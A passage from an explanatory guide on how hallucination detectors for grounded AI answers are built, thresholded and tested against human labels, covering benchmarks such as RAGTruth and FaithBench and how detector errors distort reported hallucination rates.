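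The highlighting helps an editor find the problem, but a tagger's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that the large version of LettuceDetect separated hallucinated from supported answers very well on RAGTruth's question-answering set but much less well on three other datasets.

### From a score to a label

Most of these detectors produce a number, and a threshold turns it into a label. Suppose a classifier gives the four sentences the following support scores, which are invented for illustration:

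| Sentence | Support score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy (supported) | 0.97 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Paraphrase (supported) | 0.71 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Reversal (hallucination) | 0.62 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| True addition (hallucination) | 0.20 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The same classifier misses one hallucination at a threshold of 0.50, makes no mistakes at 0.65 and produces a false alarm at 0.75. It labels the whole answer correctly at all three thresholds because it always flags the true addition, which is enough to fail the answer. An answer-level rate can therefore be right even when the detector misses the more serious error.

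Testers choose thresholds in several ways. Vectara uses 0.5 for its leaderboard, and Godbole and Jia started from the same value. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on their training data. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations.

Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can produce a detector that flags everything when most of the labelled examples are hallucinations. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds that maximised a weighted version of F1. On two sets of dialogues, two of their detectors then flagged every reply. These two still agreed with better detectors most of the time, because most of the replies were hallucinated.

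A third option is to fix the sensitivity and accept however many false alarms result. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined embedding similarity, entailment and token matching into one score, where higher means more suspicious, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. On one dataset, Sinha created the hallucinations by swapping answers between questions. These averaged 0.49, and the correct answers averaged 0.11. A threshold of 0.47 separated the two groups with no false alarms.

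On HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written plausible false answers, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. Catching 95% of the false answers required lowering the threshold to 0.06, at which point the detector also flagged every correct answer. Each of the three components also failed this way on its own, with false-alarm rates of 98–100%.

A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged only 7% of the correct HaluEval answers, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding method would still flag about 78% of the correct answers if its threshold were set to miss as many hallucinations as the judge did. A better threshold cannot fix this, because correct and hallucinated answers get nearly the same scores. Artificial test data can mislead, since swapped answers made this very weak detector look perfect.

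### Judges that follow a prompt

A judge is a general language model that receives the source, the answer and written instructions. The prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) is typical of the whole-answer approach. The judge must check that the source article supports every part of the answer, but it may accept information that it can "directly" infer, and remarks that make no specific factual claim are exempt. It reasons step by step and then gives the answer one of two labels.

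A judge can also produce a score. *FlashAttention with Statistics* uses the model's probability of replying "True" as the score, and sets the threshold on separate labelled data. The choice of labels also affects the measured hallucination rate. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) can label an answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and refusals count as hallucinations.

#### Splitting the answer into claims

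In RAGAS, a language model first breaks the answer into short statements, then decides whether the source supports each one. In the example, a perfect judge would mark two of the four statements as supported and two as unsupported, giving a faithfulness score of 0.5.

RAGAS is a procedure that a language model carries out, so its scores depend on the model used. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) ran it with GPT-5.1 and found that the scores shifted when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

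Splitting introduces errors of its own. If an answer contains "It had to pay £40,000", the first step has to replace "it" with the right company, and a wrong replacement creates a hallucination that was not in the answer. Splitting can also hide a hallucination. Suppose the answer contains "Arden Foods had to pay because the delivery was late", and the source supports both facts but not the causal link between them. If the model splits the sentence into "Arden Foods had to pay" and "The delivery was late", both statements pass and the causal claim is never checked.

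Detectors that check individual claims often raise false alarms. When Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their claim checker with the passages that RAGTruth's annotators had marked, its precision was only 0.401, meaning that about 60% of its flags did not match the annotators' marks. Long answers contain more claims, so they are more likely to include at least one false alarm.

Splitting a summary into separate claims seems to help some detectors but not others. Tamber and colleagues tested this on four sets of summaries, using balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Splitting raised the average score of AlignScore's large version from 58.3% to 65.2%, and that of HHEM-2.1-Open from 65.8% to 67.1%. GPT-4o did better with whole summaries, scoring 76.6% or 77.4% depending on the prompt, compared with 73.0% on separate claims. The prompts for GPT-4o also differed in other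 ways, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. The detectors may differ because small classifiers learned mostly from short texts, while a large model can use the surrounding context.

#### What the judge learned in training

A judge is itself a language model, so it may rely on facts from its training instead of the source. A true statement that is missing from the source tests for this. For example, a judge may mark the claim that Leeds is in England as supported even if the source never says so.

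Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a benchmark from such cases by adding a description to a name in correct news summaries. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, they added either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America". Neither description is in the article, but the first is true. Judges had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no hallucination, a true one or a false one. GPT-4o's F1 averaged 0.46 across the three categories, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The true additions were the main difficulty.

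The opposite problem arises when the source is wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o-mini score summaries of Wikipedia articles in which a false statement had replaced a true one. A summary that repeated the false statement should have scored higher, because the article supported it, but in 3.1% of cases the judge gave a higher score to a summary with the true but unsupported statement. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. These mistakes are rare, but they will be more common in documents about fiction, disputed claims or recent changes.

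More elaborate prompts do not reliably fix this. Qi and colleagues added three labelled examples to the prompt, which raised the F1 of the small Llama 3 8B by 12% on one dataset and 34% on another but barely changed GPT-4o's scores. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made almost no difference on the first dataset and lowered its F1 on the second from 0.42 to 0.37.

#### The wording of the criterion

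The definition in the prompt matters more than the prompt's length or layout. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, 2026) tested rules, an entailment model and seven language-model judges on the same 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Each detector compared an answer with a short reference answer. A human annotator had already labelled the answers for factual correctness, accepting extra details if they were true. The annotator marked 401 answers wrong and 499 correct.

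The judges worked from different prompts. One asked whether the reference supported the answer, and another asked whether the answer was factually correct. These are the errors of five detectors, added up over the three models that wrote the answers:

| Detector | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Wrong answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |
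| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |

ROUGE-L mostly missed errors here, although word-overlap metrics are known for flagging correct paraphrases as errors. The answers were much longer than the references, so even correct answers had little overlap with them, and the best thresholds were only 0.03 to 0.07. A wrong answer could therefore pass by sharing a few words with the reference.

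The entailment model and GPT-5.4 with the support prompt flagged most of the correct answers, many of which contained true details that the short reference lacked. When the researchers removed such details from a sample of answers, the false-alarm rate with the support prompt fell from 53% to 23%. Flagging these details counts as an error only because the annotator was judging factual correctness. In a grounded test with the strict definition, a detector should flag unsupported details.

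Valjakka and colleagues also checked whether the correctness prompt worked better only because it was more detailed. They gave GPT-5-mini a detailed version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. Changing the criterion made a measurable difference, but adding detail did not.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave very different results with the same support prompt, and the researchers did not find out why. Claude looks better in the table, but many of the true additions it passed might count as misses in a grounded test. The smallest judges had a different problem. With the correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers that Mistral 7B had written, up from 43 with the support prompt. It had applied the rule correctly in a check on simple cases, but often failed to do so on realistic answers.

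A tester should therefore publish the judge's name and full prompt. Valjakka and colleagues note that judgments can also change with random seeds, settings and the provider's updates, so the name of a commercial model may not be enough to reproduce a result.

### Reading a second model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 13B as it wrote grounded answers (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, 2023). The probes detected hallucinations well on the task they were trained on, but poorly on other tasks.

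Probes of this kind need access to the model that wrote the answer, which rules out most commercial systems. The same limit applies to detectors that measure how uncertain the model was about its own words. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid the problem by giving the finished answer to a second model, which they call the observer. The method has five steps:

1. The observer processes the source, the question and the answer in a single pass, without writing anything.
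2. The detector takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the observer, and keeps only those for the answer's tokens.
3. It averages them into one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
4. It standardises the list and compresses it to 512 numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, using principal component analysis. This keeps the directions in which the training examples varied most.
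5. A logistic regression turns the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{hallucinated} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth answers. Without compression, a probe at the default settings nearly memorised its training data and did much worse on new answers. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked about as well as compression. The probe would give the example answer one number for all four sentences, without showing which ones were wrong.

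Rathmayr and colleagues evaluate the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. With four observers, the probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. When the researchers instead asked the same observers whether the answers contained anything unsupported, the scores were between 0.418 and 0.728. The researchers used only one untuned prompt to ask this, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

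Probes on activations do not always outperform judges, though. Parchiev and colleagues also trained probes on a second model's hidden states and compared them with judges on RAGTruth. A small judge they had fine-tuned on that benchmark scored 0.918 to 0.935 across the three tasks, while the best probe on each task scored 0.828 to 0.880. The advantage Rathmayr and colleagues found may therefore depend on using a judge that was not trained for the task.

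In May 2026, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) had already described a detector similar to that of Rathmayr and colleagues, who say they know of no earlier probe on a model that did not write the answer. It combines 18 kinds of signal, including HHEM's score and how much attention the second model pays to the source. The best version for each of seven models reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth. On outside data, the detector's balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below MiniCheck's, partly because the researchers had cut their training sources to 1,200 characters.

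The best version of the Grounding Probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the full test set, where 34.9% of the answers contained hallucinations. On the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate was about 10%, its F1 fell to about 0.40, a weakness that matters for leaderboards.

Any detector would show part of this drop. If only 10% of the answers contained hallucinations, the F1 of the detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained would fall from 0.80 to 0.58, even if its error rates stayed the same. The probe also ranked the two GPT models' answers less accurately than those of the other four models. Its default threshold of 0.5 suited the overall mix of answers, and the researchers advise users with a different hallucination rate to set their own threshold. Many current models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have hallucination rates low enough to need a different threshold.

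A probe and a tagger make partly different mistakes, so combining them can help. A weighted average of scores from the best probe and the LettuceDetect tagger had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for the tagger alone. The probe was much better on summaries, and the tagger was slightly better on descriptions of structured data.

### The families compared

The times in this table are those that Rathmayr and colleagues measured on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

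| Detector | Input | Unit labelled | Cost | Repeatability | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Source and answer | Sentence or answer | Almost none | Exact | Paraphrase | Source words in a new arrangement |
| Name, number and date matching | Source and answer | Single item | Almost none | Exact | Different format, correct arithmetic | Right names in the wrong roles |
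| Quotation check | Source and quoted words | Quotation | Almost none | Exact | Changed punctuation | Real words with the wrong speaker |
| Entailment-style classifier (HHEM, AlignScore, MiniCheck) | Source or chunks, and a claim or answer | Claim or answer | Low; one pass per chunk and claim | High with a fixed version | Heavy paraphrase, facts spread over chunks | Small error in copied text |
| Token tagger (LettuceDetect) | Source, question and answer | Token | Low; 53–81 ms per answer | High with a fixed version | Supported text unlike its training data | Fluent rewording that adds something new |
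| Whole-answer judge | Source, answer and prompt | Answer | One call to a language model | Can change with settings and updates | Supported statement that conflicts with the judge's training | True addition |
| Claim-splitting judge (RAGAS) | Source, answer and prompts | Claim | At least two calls | As above, and the split can change too | Advice, arithmetic, "the source does not say" | Unsupported link between supported facts |
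| Grounding Probe | Source, question and answer | Answer | One pass of a second model; 60–198 ms | High with the same observer and numerical precision | Supported answer from a model that rarely hallucinates | Errors in summaries and dialogue |

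## Testing a detector against human labels

To test a detector, a tester runs it on answers that people have already labelled and counts its misses and false alarms. Those counts give its sensitivity and specificity. Many studies report only the average of the two, balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. Youden's J carries the same information on a scale where guessing scores zero:

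$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

A detector can do well on one set of labelled answers and barely beat guessing on another. RAGTruth and FaithBench, two commonly used public sets, differ in almost every important respect.

### RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 2,965 prompts to six language models and collected 17,790 answers. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023.

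Annotators marked the exact words, or span, that the source did not support. In one example, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, according to the source, and produce the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. An answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, so the annotator marked that phrase as a conflict. The other main type of error is baseless information. Annotators also recorded whether each error was evident or subtle. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span.

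These labels fit the strict definition well. Additions that are true still count as hallucinations, but they have their own tag, so a tester can calculate results with or without them. RAGTruth also counts a hallucination when an answer treats an empty data field as "no", for example by saying there is no outdoor seating when the data has no value for it. A detector that reads empty fields the same way will seem to miss these errors.

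A hallucination appears in 43% of the answers, but the rate is 69% for restaurant descriptions and about 30% for each of the other tasks. The two GPT models hallucinate in about 14% of their answers, and each of the other four does so in 47–66%. Nearly 90% of the hallucinated answers therefore come from the four weaker models, so a detector's overall sensitivity mostly reflects how well it catches those models' hallucinations.

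Niu's team set aside 450 prompts for testing, 150 per task. Each prompt has six answers, and most RAGTruth results are based on these 2,700 answers. Other researchers later added answers from Llama 3 8B, which *LUMINA* (2025) also uses, but that model is now old too.

### FaithBench

FaithBench consists of 75 articles with ten summaries each, one from each of ten models. Bao and colleagues took both from Vectara's leaderboard, where many models had already summarised the same articles. They ran five detectors on the summaries and ranked the articles by how often the detectors disagreed. They kept an article only if the detectors seriously disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries, and then removed articles that were confusing in themselves, for example because they contained stray image captions or advertisements.

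Some of the remaining passages are designed to cause errors, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession so that a model could mix them up.

To limit the cost of annotation, the FaithBench team selected cases where software struggles, since software already finds obvious hallucinations. FaithBench is good for finding a detector's weaknesses, but, as Bao and colleagues warn, it can't show how the detector would perform on ordinary summaries.

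### The 2025 comparison

Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on FaithBench and three other sets: the summaries in RAGTruth, summaries of meetings from TofuEval, and AggreFact, whose summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT. From FaithBench they used only the 599 summaries that a majority of annotators had placed at one of the extremes, "unwanted" or "consistent". These are balanced accuracies for five of the detectors, each of which judged whole summaries:

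| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6%* | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FACTS prompt | 79.3% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini-high, FACTS prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5%* | 77.4% |

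\* This detector helped to select the FaithBench articles.

No detector averaged more than 77.4%, which corresponds to a J of 0.55. OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort had the best result on FaithBench, 68.8%, but it scored 12 points below GPT-4o on the meeting summaries, so the best choice of detector depends on the kind of text.

### FaithJudge

Tamber's team did much better on FaithBench with FaithJudge, the judge whose examples are human-labelled replies to the same source. Each example is annotated with the hallucinated words, the relevant part of the source and the label. In the test, the judge received nine annotated summaries and labelled the tenth.

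With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The model flagged 322 of the 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Adding more examples raised its sensitivity considerably and lowered its specificity slightly. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini-high alone.

The 84% figure leaves out the 151 summaries labeled "benign" or "questionable". FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 benign ones. Under the strict definition, those 50 are misses, and counting them lowers its sensitivity to 74%.

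FaithJudge also needs human annotations for every article it is used on. A leaderboard that reuses a fixed set of articles needs to collect them only once, but a company whose users bring new documents every day would have to keep collecting them.

### Newer judges

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested much newer judges than those in that comparison. They ran the tests in October 2026 on 2,675 of the RAGTruth test answers. Most of the judges were decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The researchers compared these with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI.

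| Detector | Hallucinated answers missed | Supported answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Jev, from TypeSafe AI | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 2% | 70% | 64.0% |

The first two detectors in the table have the same balanced accuracy but make nearly opposite errors. According to the human labels, 35% of these answers contain a hallucination. Given the error rates in the table, a tester would measure a rate of about 52% with GPT-6 Sol and about 26% with the Perplexity model. Balanced accuracy alone would not reveal either error.

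Prompted judges have improved since 2024. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to check the RAGTruth test answers, it caught 98% of the hallucinated ones, but its precision implies that it also flagged about six in ten of the supported ones. GPT-6 Sol's false-alarm rate is about half that. Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, on RAGTruth's training set, and their figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 84%, which is at least as good as GPT-6 Sol's.

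Liu and colleagues also found that detectors are more likely to miss a hallucinated answer when it contains only one error. The Perplexity model caught 96% of answers with three or more marked spans but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the answers with one span. Stronger models tend to make isolated errors. In RAGTruth, GPT-4's hallucinated answers have 1.2 marked spans on average, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 13B. Testing a detector on answers from weak models therefore probably overstates its sensitivity to errors in answers from strong ones.

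### Where test scores mislead

#### Training on the benchmark

The fine-tuned Llama 2 had an advantage over GPT-6 Sol that it would not have on other data. Its training and test answers came from the same six models, tasks and annotation project, so it could learn the project's conventions, such as the rule about empty fields. HHEM-2.1-Open shares part of that advantage but still scored only 64.4% on the RAGTruth summaries, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on summaries that differ more from its training data.

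Kulkarni and colleagues compared six types of detector on several datasets of dialogues and question answering. One of them, a classifier called Critic that was trained on dialogues, worked well only on data similar to its training data. Its weighted F1, which averages the scores for hallucinated and supported replies, was 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of Begin, a dialogue benchmark. On HaluEval it fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, even on the dialogues. A GPT-4 judge ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 and had the best average. The detectors' scores correlated only weakly with each other, so a good result for one detector is weak evidence that another will do well.

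A tester should therefore include at least one dataset that was not used in the detector's training. This is hard to guarantee for commercial language models, because RAGTruth's labels have been public since 2024.

#### Test items that the detectors chose

Suppose a researcher tests two detectors only on the answers where they disagree. One detector is right and the other is wrong on each answer, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. If one scores 60%, the other scores 40%, even if both are right 95% of the time on ordinary answers.

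FaithBench selected its articles using five detectors, which loosens this constraint but does not remove it. In the first version of the benchmark, the five had balanced accuracies between 45% and 56%. Three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used in the selection, scored between 50% and 55%, so the articles seem to be hard for other detectors too. Still, a comparison on FaithBench is unfair to the five detectors used to select the articles, so Tamber and colleagues marked those detectors' results with an asterisk.

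#### Artificial errors

Researchers can save on annotation by asking a model to write false answers, as HaluEval does, but the results can be very misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares HaluEval with RAGTruth's question-answering task and with TRIVIA+, a benchmark the paper introduced in May 2026. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 labelled examples from three models. Its errors are natural and its sources are long, with an average of 9,300 characters and a maximum of 94,000.

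The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Part of the gap arises because F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test, as calculated from the published precision and sensitivity. With the same error rates, F1 on RAGTruth would rise only to about 0.78 if half of the answers were hallucinated.

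Invented errors seem to have a recognisable style. When the researchers plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the correct ones, while the natural hallucinations in the other two sets were mixed in with the supported answers. But this style only helps a detector that can learn it. Sinha's embedding-based detectors, which compared answers with their sources, failed on HaluEval.

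Planted errors are still useful for ruling out poor detectors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, wrote five versions of the answer to each of 100 questions, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many altered dates, names and details. They checked whether each detector's score fell as the number of errors rose. A detector that fails such a test is not worth testing further, but passing it doesn't show how many natural errors the detector would catch.

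#### Mostly clean answers

When most answers contain no hallucinations, accuracy, the share of answers a detector labels correctly, can be high even if the detector misses every hallucination. TRIVIA+ also tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on the RAGTruth questions. The judge caught 86% of the hallucinated answers and had an accuracy of 80.6%. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 82% accurate on the same answers.

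When most answers are hallucinated, a detector can seem to do well by flagging everything, as two of Kulkarni's detectors did on the dialogue sets. Under balanced accuracy, a detector that flags everything or nothing scores only 50%.

#### Thresholds tuned on the test set

If a tester tries many thresholds and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. Cross-validation avoids this by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another, then rotating the parts.

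Valjakka and colleagues compared the two approaches, using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the human labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 300 answers from Llama 3 8B, cross-validation lowered BERTScore's kappa from 0.39 to 0.32 and ROUGE-L's from 0.40 to 0.35. On answers from Gemma 2 9B, it made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined detectors by passing the cases one detector was least confident about to another. They tried 36 settings for each type of error and reported the best. Choosing the settings by cross-validation instead lowered balanced accuracy by at most 0.52 points.

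The effect is modest when a tester adjusts one or two numbers using hundreds or thousands of answers. It will be larger on a test set of 50 answers, or after someone has rewritten the judge's prompt 20 times to improve its score on the same examples.

### How far to trust the human labels

Human labels contain mistakes, and a detector is marked wrong whenever it is right and the annotator was wrong. In RAGTruth, two annotators labelled each answer independently, and a third person reviewed their annotations when they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on 78.8% of the spans. If each flagged about 43% of the answers, they would have agreed on 51% by chance, so 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

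Long sources make labeling harder. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ were each right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time, so the annotators seem to have made some of the same mistakes.

To deal with this, the team first had two people label each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. After this first round, the team removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each remaining sentence.

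Using a language model instead of people to label the data is cheaper but gives circular results. The same paper tested detectors against labels from its Claude judge, which agreed with the human labels only about 75% of the time. A variant of that judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against those labels, but 0.69 against the human labels.

#### When the models disagree with the annotators

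Some apparent false alarms are real hallucinations that the annotators missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of labelled news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases on SummEval and 15 of 21 on QAGS-C. They did so more often when both models had flagged a summary that the annotators had passed (43 of 44 cases) than when both had passed a summary that the annotators had flagged (27 of 40).

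The design favoured the models because the reviewers, two of the paper's authors, could see the models' explanations, while the original annotators had left none. The reviewers also didn't check cases where both models agreed with the label, so they could not find errors that all three shared. But 43 of 44 is hard to explain by persuasion alone, and it is consistent with FaithBench, where even specialists missed hallucinations when they worked individually. Some of the GPT-6 Sol detections counted as false alarms on RAGTruth may therefore be correct, though nobody has rechecked them.

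#### Consistent labels for the wrong question

Annotators can also agree with each other and still produce labels that are wrong for the purpose. In Valjakka's study, two people labelled the same 300 answers for factual correctness and agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.81. But on Mistral 7B's answers, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.62 using the correctness prompt and only 0.02 using the support prompt.

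A very low score can mean that the detector and the annotators used different definitions. In grounded generation, the main risk is that annotators excuse additions to the source that they know to be true, which makes a detector that correctly flags those additions seem to raise false alarms. Before blaming the detector, a tester should read 20 or 30 of the disagreements and check which definition each side applied.

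### Building a local test set

Public benchmarks can rule out a bad detector, but measuring how well a good one works on a particular company's contracts or medical notes requires labelled answers from the system being evaluated.

#### Sampling

The tester draws sources at random from real use, separately for each task, and collects a response based on each one from every model being compared. Because all models get the same sources, as in RAGTruth and FaithBench, differences between them don't come from some models getting easier documents. Deliberately difficult cases are also useful, but their results belong in a separate table.

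The number of hallucinated answers in the test set limits how precisely the test can measure a detector's sensitivity. With 50 hallucinated answers and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 200, it is between 5 and 6. If a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, finding 50 hallucinated answers requires labelling about 500.

A tester can reduce the work by labelling every answer that the detector flags and only a sample of the rest, but then has to scale up the number of hallucinations found in the sample. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 2,000 answers, and annotators confirm 150 of those. They also check 300 of the 1,800 unflagged answers and find 6 hallucinations. Those 6 represent about 36 in the full set, so the sensitivity is 150 out of 186, or 81%. Without scaling up, it would appear to be 150 out of 156, or 96%. The estimate is also rough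 because it depends on only 6 answers, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 92%.

Checking only the detector's low-confidence cases can miss most of its mistakes. Across the five types of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its mistakes with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

#### Double annotation

Two people label each answer independently, using the same written definition of hallucination that will be used to calculate the rate. They mark the exact words of each unsupported statement, note the relevant passage in the source, and record whether the statement is true. They should not know which model wrote the answer or how the detector classified it.

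A small pilot helps catch problems before the full annotation. Bao and colleagues began with 30 summaries and found that their annotators did not know enough about European sports to judge many of them, and that some source passages contained contradictions.

#### Adjudication

The tester first records how often the two annotators agreed, because discussion will raise that figure. The annotators then discuss the cases they labeled differently. Bao and colleagues told their annotators to keep their original labels if they were confident in them. A third person can decide any remaining disagreements.

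After that, answers where the detector contradicts the agreed label are worth rechecking, given what Atasoy and colleagues found. To avoid correcting the labels only in the detector's favour, the tester mixes in a similar number of answers where the detector and the label agree, and hides the detector's verdict from the reviewer.

#### Reporting

The tester splits the labelled answers into two sets, one for choosing the threshold and prompt and one for the final test, and keeps all answers based on the same source in the same set. The tester should report sensitivity and specificity for each task and each model, with the number of answers behind every figure, because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. For example, the fine-tuned Llama 2 detector caught 81% of RAGTruth's hallucinated answers overall, but 91% of the hallucinated restaurant descriptions and only 55% of the hallucinated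 summaries.

Whether those numbers are good enough depends on how often the models hallucinate. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, a detector with a specificity of 90% will wrongly flag 9.5% of all the answers, nearly twice the share that contain a hallucination. Even with the error rates of Perplexity's decision model on RAGTruth, almost half of the flags would be false. Human labels can help correct the measured rate for such errors, but the correction is less precise when false alarms outnumber real hallucinations. Very high specificity is therefore the first priority for comparing strong models. Sensitivity is the first priority if the detector is used to find answers for an editor to check, because missed hallucinations are then usually worse than false alarms.

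## How far the reported rate moves when the detector changes

The measured rate falls when a detector misses hallucinations and rises when it flags supported answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 50 of them contain hallucinations, a true rate of 5%. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported answers. It flags 135 answers in total, so the measured rate is 13.5%, which is 2.7 times the true rate.

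If $\pi$ is the true rate, the calculation is:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

A second detector, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, catches 30 of the 50 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 19 supported ones, so it reports a rate of 4.9%. This is closer to the true rate than the first detector's result because the 20 misses and 19 false alarms almost cancel. Yet the second detector is worse at telling hallucinated answers from supported ones, with a Youden's J of 0.58 against 0.70.

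The cancelling depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Reported with sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | Reported with sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 31.0% |

The first detector reports roughly the right rate for a model that hallucinates in one of every three answers, and the second does so for a model that hallucinates in one of every 20.

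Rearranging the formula makes the pattern easier to see:

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J \times \pi$$

Even a model that never hallucinates gets a measured rate equal to the detector's false-alarm rate. Each point of true hallucination rate adds only J points to that measured rate. If two models' true rates differ by 10 points, their measured rates differ by 7 points with the first detector and 5.8 points with the second.

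### Five judges on the same 320 responses

The differences between real judges can be much larger than in this example. Before releasing the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses with human labels. They published the accuracy, precision and recall for 13 combinations of judge and prompt. Those figures are consistent with humans having labeled 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, which would make the hallucination rate 21% by the human labels.

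The counts and measured rates below are calculated from the published figures, using that split. "Old" and "new" refer to the judge prompts in the benchmark's first and second versions.

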